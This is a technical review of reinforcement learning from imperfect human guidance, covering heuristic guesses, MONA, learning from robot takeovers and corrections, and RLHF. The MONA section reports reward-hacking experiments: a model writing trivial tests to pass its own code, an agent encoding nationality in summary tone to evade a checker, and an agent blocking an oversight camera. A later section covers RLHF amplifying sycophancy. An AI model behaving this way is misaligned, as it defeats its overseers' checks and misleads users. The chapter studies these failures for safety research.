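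Sun and colleagues tested the idea in simulated control tasks, with 25 runs per setting. Their guesses came from a program that had learned to predict returns from example runs by a trained agent. In Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a two-part arm, agents that looked more than one step ahead did much better than greedy ones. With episodes limited to 200 steps, agents that looked 50 or 100 steps ahead also clearly beat a standard learner without a guess. In tasks with continuous movements, such as hopping and swimming, greedy agents learned very little, and agents had to look ahead about 20 to 30 per cent of the full episode to do well. A coarse guess therefore shortened the problem, but agents still had to learn about a large part of the future from their own experience.

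### Moving from the guess to experience

The designer doesn't have to choose a fixed number of steps. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, blend the guess into the reward and lower the discount factor to match:

new reward = r(s, a) + (1 − λ)γh(s′)

new discount factor = λγ

If the environment is random, the method averages over the possible next states s′. The mixing weight λ (lambda) ranges from 0 to 1. At 0, the agent acts greedily on the guess, and at 1, it ignores the guess and faces the original task. In between, the agent in effect averages the estimates from looking one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on, with less weight on each further step. If λ is 0.95, it looks 20 steps ahead on average.

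In the three-action task, Evaluator 1's guess makes "long" worth 1.8 when the agent looks one step ahead and 3.24 when it looks further. The average is

(1 − λ) × 1.8 + λ × 3.24 = 1.8 + 1.44λ

This beats the 2 from "short" once λ exceeds 0.14. Evaluator 2's guess makes "lure" worth 4.5 at one step and 0.9 beyond that, so the average is 4.5 − 3.6λ. He is right about B and C, so "long" is worth 3.24 at any λ, and it beats "lure" once λ exceeds 0.35. The agent can find the best action even if both evaluators are wrong, as long as it gives its own experience enough weight.

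Cheng and colleagues increase λ during training, so the agent relies less on the guess as it gains experience. If λ reaches 1, a bad guess can only slow the agent's learning, but if λ stops at 0.3, Evaluator 2's mistake stays in the final policy however long the agent trains. As λ rises, though, the agent must again learn about distant rewards for itself, which was the original difficulty.

Potential-based shaping avoids this dilemma in theory because it never changes the best policy. But the agent must still add up the shaped rewards over the whole task. Cheng and colleagues point out that an agent with a perfect guess could ignore everything beyond the next step, but that shaping alone doesn't allow this shortcut. Their method allows it, but can change the best policy.

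They prove that the return an agent loses, compared with the best policy, is the sum of two parts:

lost return = regret + bias

Regret is the loss from not yet having mastered the simplified task, and it falls to zero once the agent's policy is the best one for that task. Bias is the loss from practising the simplified task instead of the real one. A low λ makes the task shorter and easier to master, which reduces regret when practice is limited, but it gives errors in the guess more influence. An agent that can practise only briefly may therefore get a better return by accepting some bias than by trying to learn everything from the task reward.

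### Overestimates and underestimates

In a task that never ends, an error that is the same in every state causes no bias, because it only adds a constant to every reward.

In a task that ends, a uniform error is sure to leave the agent's choice unchanged only if it also applies to the end. Suppose someone undervalues A, B, C and D by 2 each but knows that nothing follows the end of an episode. A greedy agent then values "long" at 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44 and takes "short". If the person also valued the end at −2, the value of "short" would fall to 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 and the agent would take "long" again. General pessimism about the future can therefore make an agent finish too early.

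For errors that vary between states, Cheng and colleagues prove that

bias ≤ (1 − λ)γ × (U + O)

U measures underestimation by adding up how far the guess falls below the true value in each state along the best path. O measures overestimation by adding up, for each state the agent's own policy visits, how far the guess exceeds the best value attainable in the simplified task.

Underestimates therefore matter only along the best path. If a person undervalues a dead end such as D, the agent has one more reason to avoid it. Overestimates matter wherever the agent goes, because an overvalued state can draw it off the best path, where it depends on the person's estimates of states it should not have visited. Distant overestimates also count for more than distant underestimates, because the weight on O is multiplied by γ at each step and the weight on U by the smaller factor λγ.

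With λ at 0, Evaluator 1's guess for B is 1.6 too low, and "short" ends the episode before any overestimate can matter. The limit on the bias is 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44, and the actual loss is 1.24. Evaluator 2 underestimates nothing on the best path, but his guess for D is 4 too high. His limit is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and the actual loss is 2.34. These limits are much closer to the actual losses than the figure of 72 above because they count only errors in states that matter.

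A guess that is consistently cautious removes the overestimation part. Cheng and colleagues call a guess improvable if, in every state,

h(s) ≤ the highest value of r(s, a) + γh(s′) over the available actions

In other words, the guess for a state never exceeds what the agent would expect after looking one step ahead. Evaluator 1's guesses pass this test in every state. At B, for example, she guesses 2, and looking one step ahead gives 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. Evaluator 2's guesses fail it at D, where he guesses 5 but the best step gives 1. If a guess passes the test, O can't be positive.

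Impatient people who understand the environment pass the test when no future reward is negative, because discounting too steeply can only lower their guesses. When a loss lies ahead, they underestimate it and so overrate the state. Their guesses are therefore safer in tasks with delayed rewards than in tasks with delayed harm.

Even an improvable guess can mislead the agent, as Evaluator 1's does when λ is below 0.14. Cheng and colleagues illustrate the problem with a row of ten states. The agent starts at the third. Going left soon brings a reward of 0.1, while going right first costs 0.2 but pays more in the long run. They compared two guesses, both improvable:

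- the true values for a short-sighted agent
- the true values for an agent that moves at random.

The random agent collects less reward from the starting point, but its values rise and fall in roughly the same places as the best possible values. With λ at 0.5, the random agent's values led to the best policy, but the short-sighted agent's values didn't. A person who rates states by imagining their own short-sighted choices could mislead the agent in the same way, even if they predict the results of those choices perfectly.

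### Results with simulated robots and games

Cheng and colleagues tested their method on five simulated robot tasks, with 30 runs for each. In one task, a robot arm had to reach a target and received a reward of −1 at every step until it got there. The guess was based on the distance between the hand and the target. A standard learner struggled with this task, with or without potential-based shaping. With the new method, the arm learned much faster.

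In the other four tasks, the robots received frequent rewards for moving. The guesses came from about 500,000 steps of data collected with 50 policies of varying quality, and the learners also started by imitating these data. The method again sped up learning, though only slightly for HalfCheetah, a running robot. A swimming robot may have settled on a worse final policy. Lowering the discount factor without a useful guess didn't help, so the speedup depended on the information in the guess.

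Potential-based shaping did worse than learning from the original reward, even though it used the same guesses. Cheng and colleagues say this is because shaping changes the scale of the rewards, to which the learning algorithm is sensitive, and doesn't shorten the task. Sun and colleagues, using a different algorithm, found that shaping over the full horizon did better than no shaping in their continuous control tasks. The same theorem about the best policy applies in both cases, so it evidently can't be used to predict how fast a particular algorithm will learn.

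The best λ was often slightly below 1. For a one-legged hopping robot, a λ of 0.95 reduced the effective horizon from about 1,000 steps to 20, and raising it above 0.98 made performance worse. In three of the five tasks, the best settings kept λ almost constant, so the guess influenced learning throughout training. This was reasonable for guesses based on measured returns or distances. But if the guesses came from a person who makes Evaluator 2's kind of mistake, tuning λ for learning speed might leave the error in the final policy.

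The researchers also tried to make their guesses more cautious by giving unfamiliar states the lowest return in the data. This slightly improved the results for HalfCheetah but worsened them for two other robots. The adjustment didn't meet the conditions of their theorem about cautious guesses, so the result doesn't contradict the theorem. But it shows that simply lowering uncertain estimates doesn't reliably help.

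In a further test with 16 video games, the method improved learning in half and made little difference in most of the others. The researchers used the same settings for every game and suggest that adjusting λ to the quality of the guess would help. For a human guess, that would require measuring the person's foresight during training.

### MONA: a short horizon as a safety measure

So far, a short horizon has been a compromise that makes learning easier. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use it in *MONA* to stop an agent from learning plans that people don't understand. Their concern is reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Reward hacking is especially hard to detect when it takes several steps, each of which may look harmless.

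MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest value of

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval of an overseer, who estimates how much the action improves the agent's future prospects. As with TAMER, the agent doesn't add up future rewards. Training therefore gives it no reason to set up a trick that pays off later, unless the overseer approves of the step that sets it up.

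If r_A is γ times the overseer's guess of the next state's long-run value, MONA is the same as Cheng and colleagues' method with λ fixed at 0. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent finds the best policy if the overseer knows the true long-run value of every state. If the overseer instead knows how well an expert would do from each state, the agent does at least as well as the expert. If the overseer misjudges those values, the error can hurt the agent's performance as much as any other bad guess can hurt a greedy agent's.

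A MONA agent takes "short" when Evaluator 1 oversees it and "lure" when Evaluator 2 does. More training can't correct either mistake because the agent never learns from the later rewards.

The same property protects the agent when the task reward is wrong. If the reward of 4 after C is a programming error and should be 2, an ordinary learner wrongly takes "long", while a MONA agent with Evaluator 1 takes "short". The agent can't distinguish an overseer who undervalues "long" by mistake from one who has noticed that the reward is wrong, because both could give it the same number. The case for MONA therefore depends on whether the designer trusts the overseer's foresight more than the measured outcome.

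### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings, and in each they gave the ordinary learner the same rewards, including the approval.

In the first setting, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the first copy learned to write correct but trivial tests. After about 500 training steps, it typically repeated one test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged.

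The MONA agent got no credit for writing tests that it would later pass, so it had no incentive to make them easy. It earned less of the measured reward but did better on hidden tests of the code. The researchers ran each method ten times. They had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement in training, so the experiment doesn't show how often models would write easy tests in ordinary use.

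The second setting was a loan decision. The agent summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while income and expenses predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

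The ordinary learner scored more than 0.4, although its summaries almost never triggered a program that checked for mentions of nationality. It had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, its performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4 with or without the change. The researchers ran each method five times.

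The third setting, Camera Dropbox, was a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 points per step. Its designers wanted it to push in only one box, so a camera ended the episode when it detected a box falling in. But the agent could block the camera with a box and then push in both.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports figures from the original team's released data. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to hacking in 91.5 per cent of cases and to the intended behaviour in 7.7 per cent. With MONA and a perfect overseer, the figures were 0.0 and 99.9 per cent. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training with an agent that always blocked the camera, and the agent unlearned this behaviour. MONA had therefore changed which behaviour was rewarded, as well as making the agent less likely to discover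 that it could block the camera.

None of the three settings used a human overseer. The approval came from a language model in the first two and from a calculation in the third. In the programming and loan tasks, it covered only some of what makes a good test or a good summary. MONA can evidently work with limited approval, but these overseers weren't systematically wrong about where an action would lead.

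### What poor foresight costs

In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues gradually worsened the overseer's foresight. They calculated the true values for a policy that behaved as intended, then added random errors. The agents planned from a table of these noisy values, so the errors didn't average out as they would over many separate judgements.

With accurate approval, an agent that looked only one step ahead behaved as intended. As errors in the approval grew, the agent failed more often and needed a longer horizon to complete the task, which also made hacking more likely. Even with large errors, agents with an intermediate horizon did well without hacking. But in practice designers don't know how many steps a hack would take, so Farquhar and colleagues advise them to estimate cautiously.

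When the errors in the approval had a standard deviation of 0.9, nearly as large as the reward for a box, agents hacked more than agents that received no approval. The agents without approval needed a longer horizon to learn the task at all.

Looking further ahead does not always improve the result. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91 because it chooses a path that ends badly. The limits that Sun and colleagues proved fall steadily with each extra step, but the actual return can go up or down until the agent looks all the way to the end.

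MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by the Go program AlphaGo that an overseer would probably have disapproved of, because it looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. For this reason, they didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, when they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They developed it for more capable systems whose plans people can't reliably judge.

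### Why the overseer can't simply watch the outcome

Letting the overseer see what an action leads to before approving it can make up for poor foresight, but it can also undo MONA's protection. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's prediction with the actual result of passing the summary to a separate copy of the model, which made the loan decision and didn't learn. The agent quickly learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries again, because this influenced the copy's decisions and so earned more approval.

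An overseer can decide what to approve in several ways, ranging from safe but restrictive to powerful but risky. The safest overseer approves an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves. A less restrictive overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next. The riskiest runs the whole plan in the real environment and bases approval on the final reward, which is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

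More accurate forecasts can cause the same problem. The overseer could use a prediction market, where people bet on future events, to forecast an action's reward. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve of the summary without knowing why it worked. MONA needs an overseer who can judge whether the consequences would be desirable, and a correct reward forecast isn't enough for that.

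Heath tried to replace the perfect overseer in Camera Dropbox with one that had to learn. One simple model estimated the probability of intended behaviour, another estimated the probability of hacking, and the approval was the difference between the two estimates.

| | Ordinary learning | MONA, perfect overseer | MONA, best learned overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
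| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | about 1 million | about 1 million | 1,536 |

The learned overseer prevented hacking, but the agent rarely did what its designers wanted. The short training makes the result hard to interpret. Heath notes that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, and that longer training might improve its performance or bring the hacking back. Most settings also had only one run.

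## Learning from human takeovers and corrections

Besides judging a real robot's behavior, a supervisor can often use a controller to take over when the robot seems to be heading for trouble. People can also review a recording afterwards and mark a better action for a particular moment, which researchers call a correction.

When a person takes over, an agent can copy what they did, or it can treat the takeover as a sign that something was going wrong and use reinforcement learning to learn what to do instead. An agent that copies is limited by both the person's skill at the controls and their foresight. An agent that learns from the timing of takeovers can become more skilled than the person, but it still depends on their foresight, because someone who misjudges consequences will take over at the wrong moments.

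### Copying the person or avoiding the takeover

The simplest way to imitate a person is to record what they do in each state and train the agent to do the same. A small mistake can then take the agent to a state the person never showed it, where it makes a bigger one, so the total error can grow with the square of the episode's length. The DAgger family of methods collects the person's actions in the states the agent itself reaches, and the error then grows only in proportion to the episode's length. In HG-DAgger, a variant for robots, the person watches the agent and takes over when they see fit.

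These methods train the agent to match the person, so even an agent that copies perfectly does no better than the person. Suppose a supervisor knows that "long" is the best action in the three-action task and takes over whenever the agent starts anything else, but she is clumsy and steers into "lure" six times out of ten. An agent that copies her actions in the same proportions earns 0.4 × 3.24 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.84 on average. If it settles on her most frequent action, it earns only 0.9.

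Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, proposed using the takeover itself as the reward:

reward = −1 for the step just before a takeover, 0 for every other step

The program still stores the person's actions as experience, but the agent doesn't have to imitate them. The clumsy supervisor's takeovers penalise "short" and "lure" but not "long", so an agent that avoids takeovers learns "long" and earns 3.24.

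Reinforcement learning also passes the penalty back to earlier steps, which helps when people react late. Luo and colleagues describe a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car trained to copy the driver learns to brake at the last moment, while one trained to avoid takeovers can learn to stay out of such situations.

According to the RLIF analysis, reinforcement learning can reach the best policy with enough data even if the person's own actions are poor, provided that people are more likely to step in after a bad action than after a good one. In the experiments, each simulated person had a policy for steering and a separate value function for deciding when to step in. The person usually took over when the agent's action had a lower value under this function than the person's own action, by more than a set margin. On average, RLIF did two to three times as well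 as the best DAgger variants, and its lead grew as the person's steering got worse.

Bad foresight affects training through that separate value function. Even if Evaluator 1 were skilled at the controls, she would take over every time the agent started "long", so RLIF would teach the agent to take "short".

### What avoiding takeovers leaves open

A supervisor who steps in only to prevent accidents gives the agent little information about the goal. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, tested this with a simulated lander whose supervisor stepped in when it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid the ground altogether.

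They represent each policy as a point that records how often the agent takes each action in each state. The expected rate of takeovers is a linear function of that point, so the policies with the fewest takeovers form one face of the shape that contains all possible policies. If the person takes over at every action that differs from the best policy, this face is a single point, the best policy. If the person prevents only one bad action, the face contains many policies, good and bad. In the three-action task, a person who stops only "lure" leaves the agent indifferent between policies with returns of 2 and 3.24.

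Pronovost and colleagues break such ties by keeping the agent close to the policy it started with, which helps if that policy already contains useful knowledge of the task. A task reward, where one exists, can break them directly. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a simulated cabinet-opening task to compare the original RLIF with a version that added rewards for success and penalties for unsafe behaviour. The two versions did about equally well for 3,000 training steps, after which the original got rapidly worse.

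### Takeovers that hide the evidence

A task reward can't correct a false belief about danger if the person never lets the agent collect that reward. Some participants in the randomised trial with the cartoon elf steered her away from a path because they had read that the ground was slippery. Someone with the same belief who could take control of the agent would pull it back each time it approached the edge. The agent would never find out that the path was safe, and neither would the person, who would see only that each takeover had ended without an accident.

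An agent can recover from bad advice more easily than from bad takeovers. With action biasing, an occasional random action lets the agent test what the person dislikes, but a takeover cancels the random action too. Suppose Evaluator 1 overrides "long" at A in 95 per cent of attempts and takes "short" instead. An agent that tries "long" in one episode out of thirty then succeeds in taking it only once in 600 episodes. The three trips it needs to learn the true value of "long" take about 1,800 episodes on average instead of 90. If she overrides every attempt, the agent cannot learn that value however long it trains.

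Penalising takeovers makes the problem worse, because the program counts each one as further evidence against "long". Neither removing the penalty nor fading provides the missing experience. The agent can learn the truth about "long" only if it keeps exploring and Evaluator 1 holds back for a while.

Researchers have asked operators to do this for a different reason: frequent takeovers slow learning. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, wrote a procedure for people supervising a robot arm. After a few full demonstrations, operators were to leave the robot alone when it strayed badly and let the episode time out. If it strayed twice at the same place, they were to step in early the next time. Limits on the arm's movement meant that these mistakes did little damage. An operator who believed the next mistake would break the robot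 would find the procedure much harder to follow.

A program can also reserve time for unassisted practice. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses an automated helper to assist the robot during training. A helper that works well early on can deprive the robot of practice, so the system regularly stops the helper from intervening. These unassisted periods get longer when the robot makes enough progress along a demonstrated path, and shorter when it strays too far from that path. Over five real tasks, the robot succeeded in 89.67 per cent of trials on average, with a human intervention rate of 0.77 per cent.

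The same idea would only partly solve the problem of false beliefs, because a person can still end the practice period by taking over. A robot that tries a route far from the demonstrated one may get less time to practise.

### When people step in and how well they steer

Real takeovers don't fit RLIF's assumption well. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm in three tasks, for a total of about 200,000 steps. The researchers trained a strong reference agent for each task and used its value estimates to analyse the takeovers. The robot's latest action was about equally good whether or not the person stepped in. The difference lay in recent progress, which they measured as

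V(now) − V(k steps earlier)

People tended to take over when the value had levelled off or fallen. In held-out data, a rule based on progress caught 61 per cent of takeovers, compared with 45 per cent for a rule based on the latest action. But only 18 per cent of the progress rule's alarms matched a real takeover, so the timing remained hard to predict.

Participants often steered poorly. According to the reference estimates, their actions led to paths that were on average 3.16 times as long as the best one, compared with 1.91 times for full demonstrations. About 30 per cent of takeovers moved the robot further from success. Even so, the participant's action was better than the robot's in 52 to 70 per cent of cases, depending on the participant.

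These participants reacted to stalls that also showed up in good long-run estimates, so they weren't obviously short-sighted. But progress was easy to see in their tasks, such as lifting an object. If the right plan looked like a stall, as a long detour might, the same habit could lead people to interrupt it.

People are also inconsistent about when to step in. Zhang and colleagues had two operators watch 100 videos of robot failures five times each and mark when they would take over. For both operators, more than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second between viewings. For the less consistent operator, 13 per cent differed by more than 3.3 seconds.

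### Deciding how closely to copy

Copying gives a robot a fast start, and the task reward can take it past the person's level. Zhao and colleagues' method, SiLRI, therefore copies people most closely in the states where they act most consistently. It fits a model to the person's recorded actions that gives their average action m(s) and its spread σ(s) in each state. It then trains the robot's policy π to minimise

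[−Q(s, π(s)) + w(s) × (distance from π(s) to m(s))²] / (1 + w(s))

The agent learns Q from the task reward, which was 10 for success and −0.05 for every other step. The copying weight w(s) rises while the squared distance is greater than 6σ(s) + 0.1, and falls towards zero otherwise.

The researchers tested SiLRI on eight real tasks with two types of robot arm. One task was hanging a decorative knot on a small hook, which could take the operators a long time because the knot changed shape. SiLRI reached a stable success rate of 100 per cent after 60 minutes, while HG-DAgger's fell to 40 per cent as it copied more poor takeovers. When the researchers moved the knot just before the robot picked it up, SiLRI's success rate fell to 53 per cent, still twice HG-DAgger's.

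In a bin-closing task, a version with no copying did about as well in the end but took 13 minutes longer. A version with the copying weight fixed at 0.5 started fast, then got worse as more poor takeovers came in.

Zhao and colleagues also compared a skilled operator, who needed 99 steps on average to push a T-shaped block into place, with an unskilled one, who needed 125. Near the end of training, SiLRI succeeded about 74 per cent of the time, averaged over one training run with each operator. HG-DAgger averaged 63 per cent, and its results varied more. Two runs are too few to measure the effect of skill precisely.

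Spread measures noise, so SiLRI has no protection against consistent mistakes. Evaluator 1 takes "short" every time, so her spread is close to zero, and the program raises the copying weight whenever the agent moves away from her choice.

Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, set the weight by comparing the person's action with the agent's own. In states where the person has taken over, the program trains the weight towards

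1 / (1 + e^−D), where D = Q(s, person's action) − Q(s, agent's action)

If the two actions look equally good, this target is 0.5. Elsewhere, the program pushes the weight towards zero. The agent then moves its action towards the person's and away from the action they rejected, in proportion to the weight.

This can correct a consistent mistake, but only after the agent has found evidence of it. While the agent still estimates "long" at 0 and "short" at 2, Evaluator 1's takeovers get a target weight of 0.88. Once it has learned that "long" is worth 3.24, the target weight falls to 0.22.

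Mo and colleagues compared several methods on a real robot arm. HIL-SERL, one of the older methods, learns from the task reward and uses both the robot's actions and the person's as experience. The table shows how often the trained robots succeeded without help.

| Method | Press a bell | Push a ball | Move a sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger (copying only) | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HIL-SERL | 98% | 36% | 16% |
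| SiLRI | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |

In a further test with the sandbag, operators moved the robot away from danger but not towards the goal. SiLRI's success rate dropped from 66 to 30 per cent and OHP-RL's from 68 to 52 per cent. The result favours OHP-RL when corrections are crude, as an overcautious supervisor's might be. But the test changed where the operators steered and didn't give them false beliefs about when to step in.

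Removing the task reward from OHP-RL's policy training reduced success on the bell task from 100 to 34 per cent. With the weight on the person's influence fixed at 0.5 in every state, success was 76 per cent. When the researchers kept the weight low elsewhere but aimed for a constant 0.5 in takeover states, the robot succeeded every time, though more slowly. On this easy task, limiting the person's influence to the right states evidently mattered more than comparing the Q-values.

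### Penalties and bonuses for takeovers

GAINS learns from rewards instead of copying the person. The agent gets 10 for success and −1 for the step before a takeover, and the designer balances success against avoiding takeovers by choosing the sizes of these rewards. Because people are inconsistent about when they take over, the same action may lead to success on one occasion and a takeover on another. GAINS estimates the whole distribution of these outcomes, whereas an ordinary Q-value gives only their average.

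During training, the agent samples several possible actions and picks the one with the best average over its worst outcomes, usually the worst 50 or 70 per cent. Suppose one action returns 8 half the time and −1 otherwise, and another always returns 3. The first has the higher overall average, 3.5, but its worst half averages −1, so a cautious agent takes the second.

In a simulated box-arranging task, GAINS succeeded 94 per cent of the time, 44 percentage points more than RLIF with the same task rewards. Removing the cautious choice of actions lowered the success rate by 13.4 per cent and led to more safety violations. In this task, people decided when to step in, but trained programs carried out the takeovers. In two real tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, people did both, and GAINS passed 90 per cent success within 35 to 60 minutes.

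Caution makes sense if takeovers signal real danger. If Evaluator 1 blocks 19 out of 20 attempts at "long", the worst half of the outcomes of "long" are all takeovers, so the one attempt that gets through doesn't affect the agent's choice.

Q-OIL, the method that Teegavarapu and colleagues developed from their recordings, instead adds a bonus to the person's actions during a takeover. This encourages the agent to explore what the person did. If the agent learned from the bonus in the usual way, it would also come to value the mistakes that made the person step in. The researchers therefore train two value estimates. One learns from the task reward alone, and the other, which guides the policy, moves towards

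task reward + bonus + γ × (task-only estimate for the next state)

The bonus therefore raises the value of the person's action but not of the steps that led to the takeover.

As takeovers become rarer, they make up a smaller share of the stored experience, so the bonus has less influence. If a false belief makes someone keep stepping in, the bonus won't fade. Q-OIL also copies the person's actions with a small weight, fixed at about 0.1.

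In tests with one operator and three real tasks on a single robot arm, Q-OIL had 10 to 50 per cent higher success rates than competing methods. The researchers then used it to improve a pretrained two-armed robot and compared it with the same method without the bonus. Q-OIL put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 trials, while the version without the bonus never did. Q-OIL also poured coffee beans from a test tube in seven trials out of ten, compared with three for the other version. In both tasks, people controlled the robot for a smaller share of the training steps with Q-OIL.

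None of these robot experiments deliberately used operators who misjudged long-term consequences. The operators' known flaws were clumsy steering and inconsistent timing, so it is unclear how well the methods would handle consistent errors in predicting those consequences.

### When the task reward is flawed too

All four methods rely on the task reward to override the person's input. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, studied the case where the reward is a proxy, meaning that it only roughly approximates what the designer wants. A person looks at short recorded segments of the agent's behaviour and can mark a better action in each. In the experiments, at most 1 per cent of the agent's steps had such a label.

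After each round of labelling, their program, ICoPro, trains the agent in two phases. In the finetuning phase, the agent learns from the labels alone. If the person chose action a* in state s, the program reduces

max over a of [Q(s, a) + margin(a)] − Q(s, a*)

where the margin is 0 for a* and 0.05 for every other action. This expression reaches zero once a* leads every other action by at least 0.05. The phase ends when the agent's preferred action matches more than 98 per cent of the labels.

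In the propagation phase, the agent learns from the proxy reward with a form of Q-learning. This also passes the effect of a label back to earlier states, because raising the value of a corrected action raises the value of the steps that lead to it. The program keeps enforcing the labels so that the agent doesn't forget them. In unlabelled states, it uses the choices of a recent copy of the agent as substitute labels, which keeps learning stable. Imitating the labels and learning from the reward have equal weight in this phase, although Jiang and colleagues note that a designer could change this if either source seemed less reliable.

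The ICoPro experiments used video games and simulated labellers, which were agents trained for a limited time. The proxy reward recorded whether each score change was a gain or a loss, but not its size. The table shows average scores with the larger number of labels, and the labels-only column gives the better result from two copying methods.

| Game | Proxy reward only | Labels only | Both (ICoPro) | Labeller |
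|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 2.0 | 25.0 | 61.5 | 66.1 |
| Seaquest | 707 | 790 | 1,275 | 1,072 |
| Hero | 19,414 | 14,289 | 23,344 | 26,866 |
| Alien | 1,320 | 2,360 | 2,360 | 2,909 |

Using both sources was clearly better in three of these games. In Alien, copying the same labels worked just as well.

The researchers then tested ICoPro with worse labels. It performed well when they replaced less than a quarter of the labels with random actions. When they used weaker labellers, whose mistakes were more systematic, ICoPro still outperformed those labellers in most cases. But more labels from a weak labeller tended to make the agent worse, which wasn't generally true of labels with random errors. This again reflects the difference between noise and bias. ICoPro also reuses the labels in every finetuning phase, so a mistake that Evaluator 1 repeats would come back each time.

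In a small test with real people, 500 labels were enough to train an agent that won at Pong by 7.83 points on average, while an agent that only copied the labels lost by 11.26. In a driving task, the car that used both sources crashed in 22 per cent of episodes, compared with 41 per cent for the car that only copied. It also drove slightly faster.

Jiang and colleagues reason that the reward and the person are probably wrong in different situations, so each can correct the other. They don't prove when this works, and they leave to future work which kinds of errors would guarantee that it works. As with MONA, the difficulty is that the agent can't tell a label that corrects a faulty reward from one that is wrong.

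Errors in the reward and the corrections can also reinforce each other. Suppose the designer mistakenly sets the reward for leaving D to 5, and Evaluator 2, who believes D is worth 5, supplies the corrections. Both then steer the agent towards "lure", and nothing in the agent's experience contradicts them. This is most likely when the same person writes the reward and corrects the agent, because one false belief can then distort both.

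## Language models: human approval with and without a checkable reward

A robot learning to ring a bell gets its reward when the bell rings, whatever its supervisor thought of the attempt. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, only sometimes have a reward like that. A program can check a model's answer to a mathematics problem against the correct one. But if the model advises someone about a quarrel with a friend, the training process has no record of how the quarrel ended, so it has to rely on human approval instead.

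In reinforcement learning terms, the user's prompt is the state, the model's whole response is usually the action, and the policy is the probability of each possible response given the prompt.

### From comparisons to a learned reward

In RLHF for language models, people compare two responses to the same prompt instead of two clips. Developers then train a reward model, which gives each response a score r, so that the difference between two scores predicts the choice:

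P(response 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If 60 per cent of people prefer response 1, the difference settles at ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. The language model then practises on many prompts with this score as its reward, and a penalty keeps it from moving too far from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the ideal result as

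new probability ∝ old probability × e^(ηr)

where η (eta) measures how strongly training pursues the score.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm what a user believes even when the user is wrong. Suppose a user states a false belief, the original model is equally likely to agree or to correct it, and 60 per cent of raters prefer the agreeing response. After training, the model agrees 60 per cent of the time if η is 1, 88 per cent if η is 5, and 98 per cent if η is 10. Hiring more raters would not prevent this increase, because it would only make the estimate of the 60 per cent more precise.

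Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes agreement more common on a prompt exactly when agreeing responses have a higher average of e^(ηr) than corrections do, where r is a response's score and η is the strength of training. When training is weak, the group with the higher average score becomes more common. Under strong training, a few very high scores can outweigh a lower average. Suppose corrections always score 0.1, while agreeing responses score 5 one time in a hundred and 0 otherwise. Corrections have the higher average score, 0.1 against 0.05, so weak training makes them more common. With η at 1, the averages of e^(ηr) are 1.11 for corrections and 2.47 for agreeing responses, so training makes agreement more common.

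The size of the change also depends on the original model. If it already corrects a false belief almost every time, there are few agreeing responses to reinforce and its behaviour barely changes. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often gave agreeing responses higher scores, and that this changed behaviour in every configuration they tried. They suggest subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its original level. A designer can only do this for a bias that somebody has already noticed.

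### Why conversation has no second opinion

A reward model that rewards agreement with false claims may accurately reflect what raters preferred. If a program that checks answers did the same, Shapira and colleagues would call it a faulty specification, which a designer could repair.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that preference comparisons work well where people can judge success immediately, such as whether a response followed instructions or produced working code. But people also ask chatbots about relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals. The consequences of that advice appear days or weeks later, and companies rarely learn what they were. A rater who compares two responses in a single session has to guess at the consequences, and a response that feels supportive has an advantage over one that is uncomfortable but useful.

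Fading offers no protection either when there is no task reward. If training gave less weight to human approval of a model's personal advice, there would be no other evidence about the advice's consequences.

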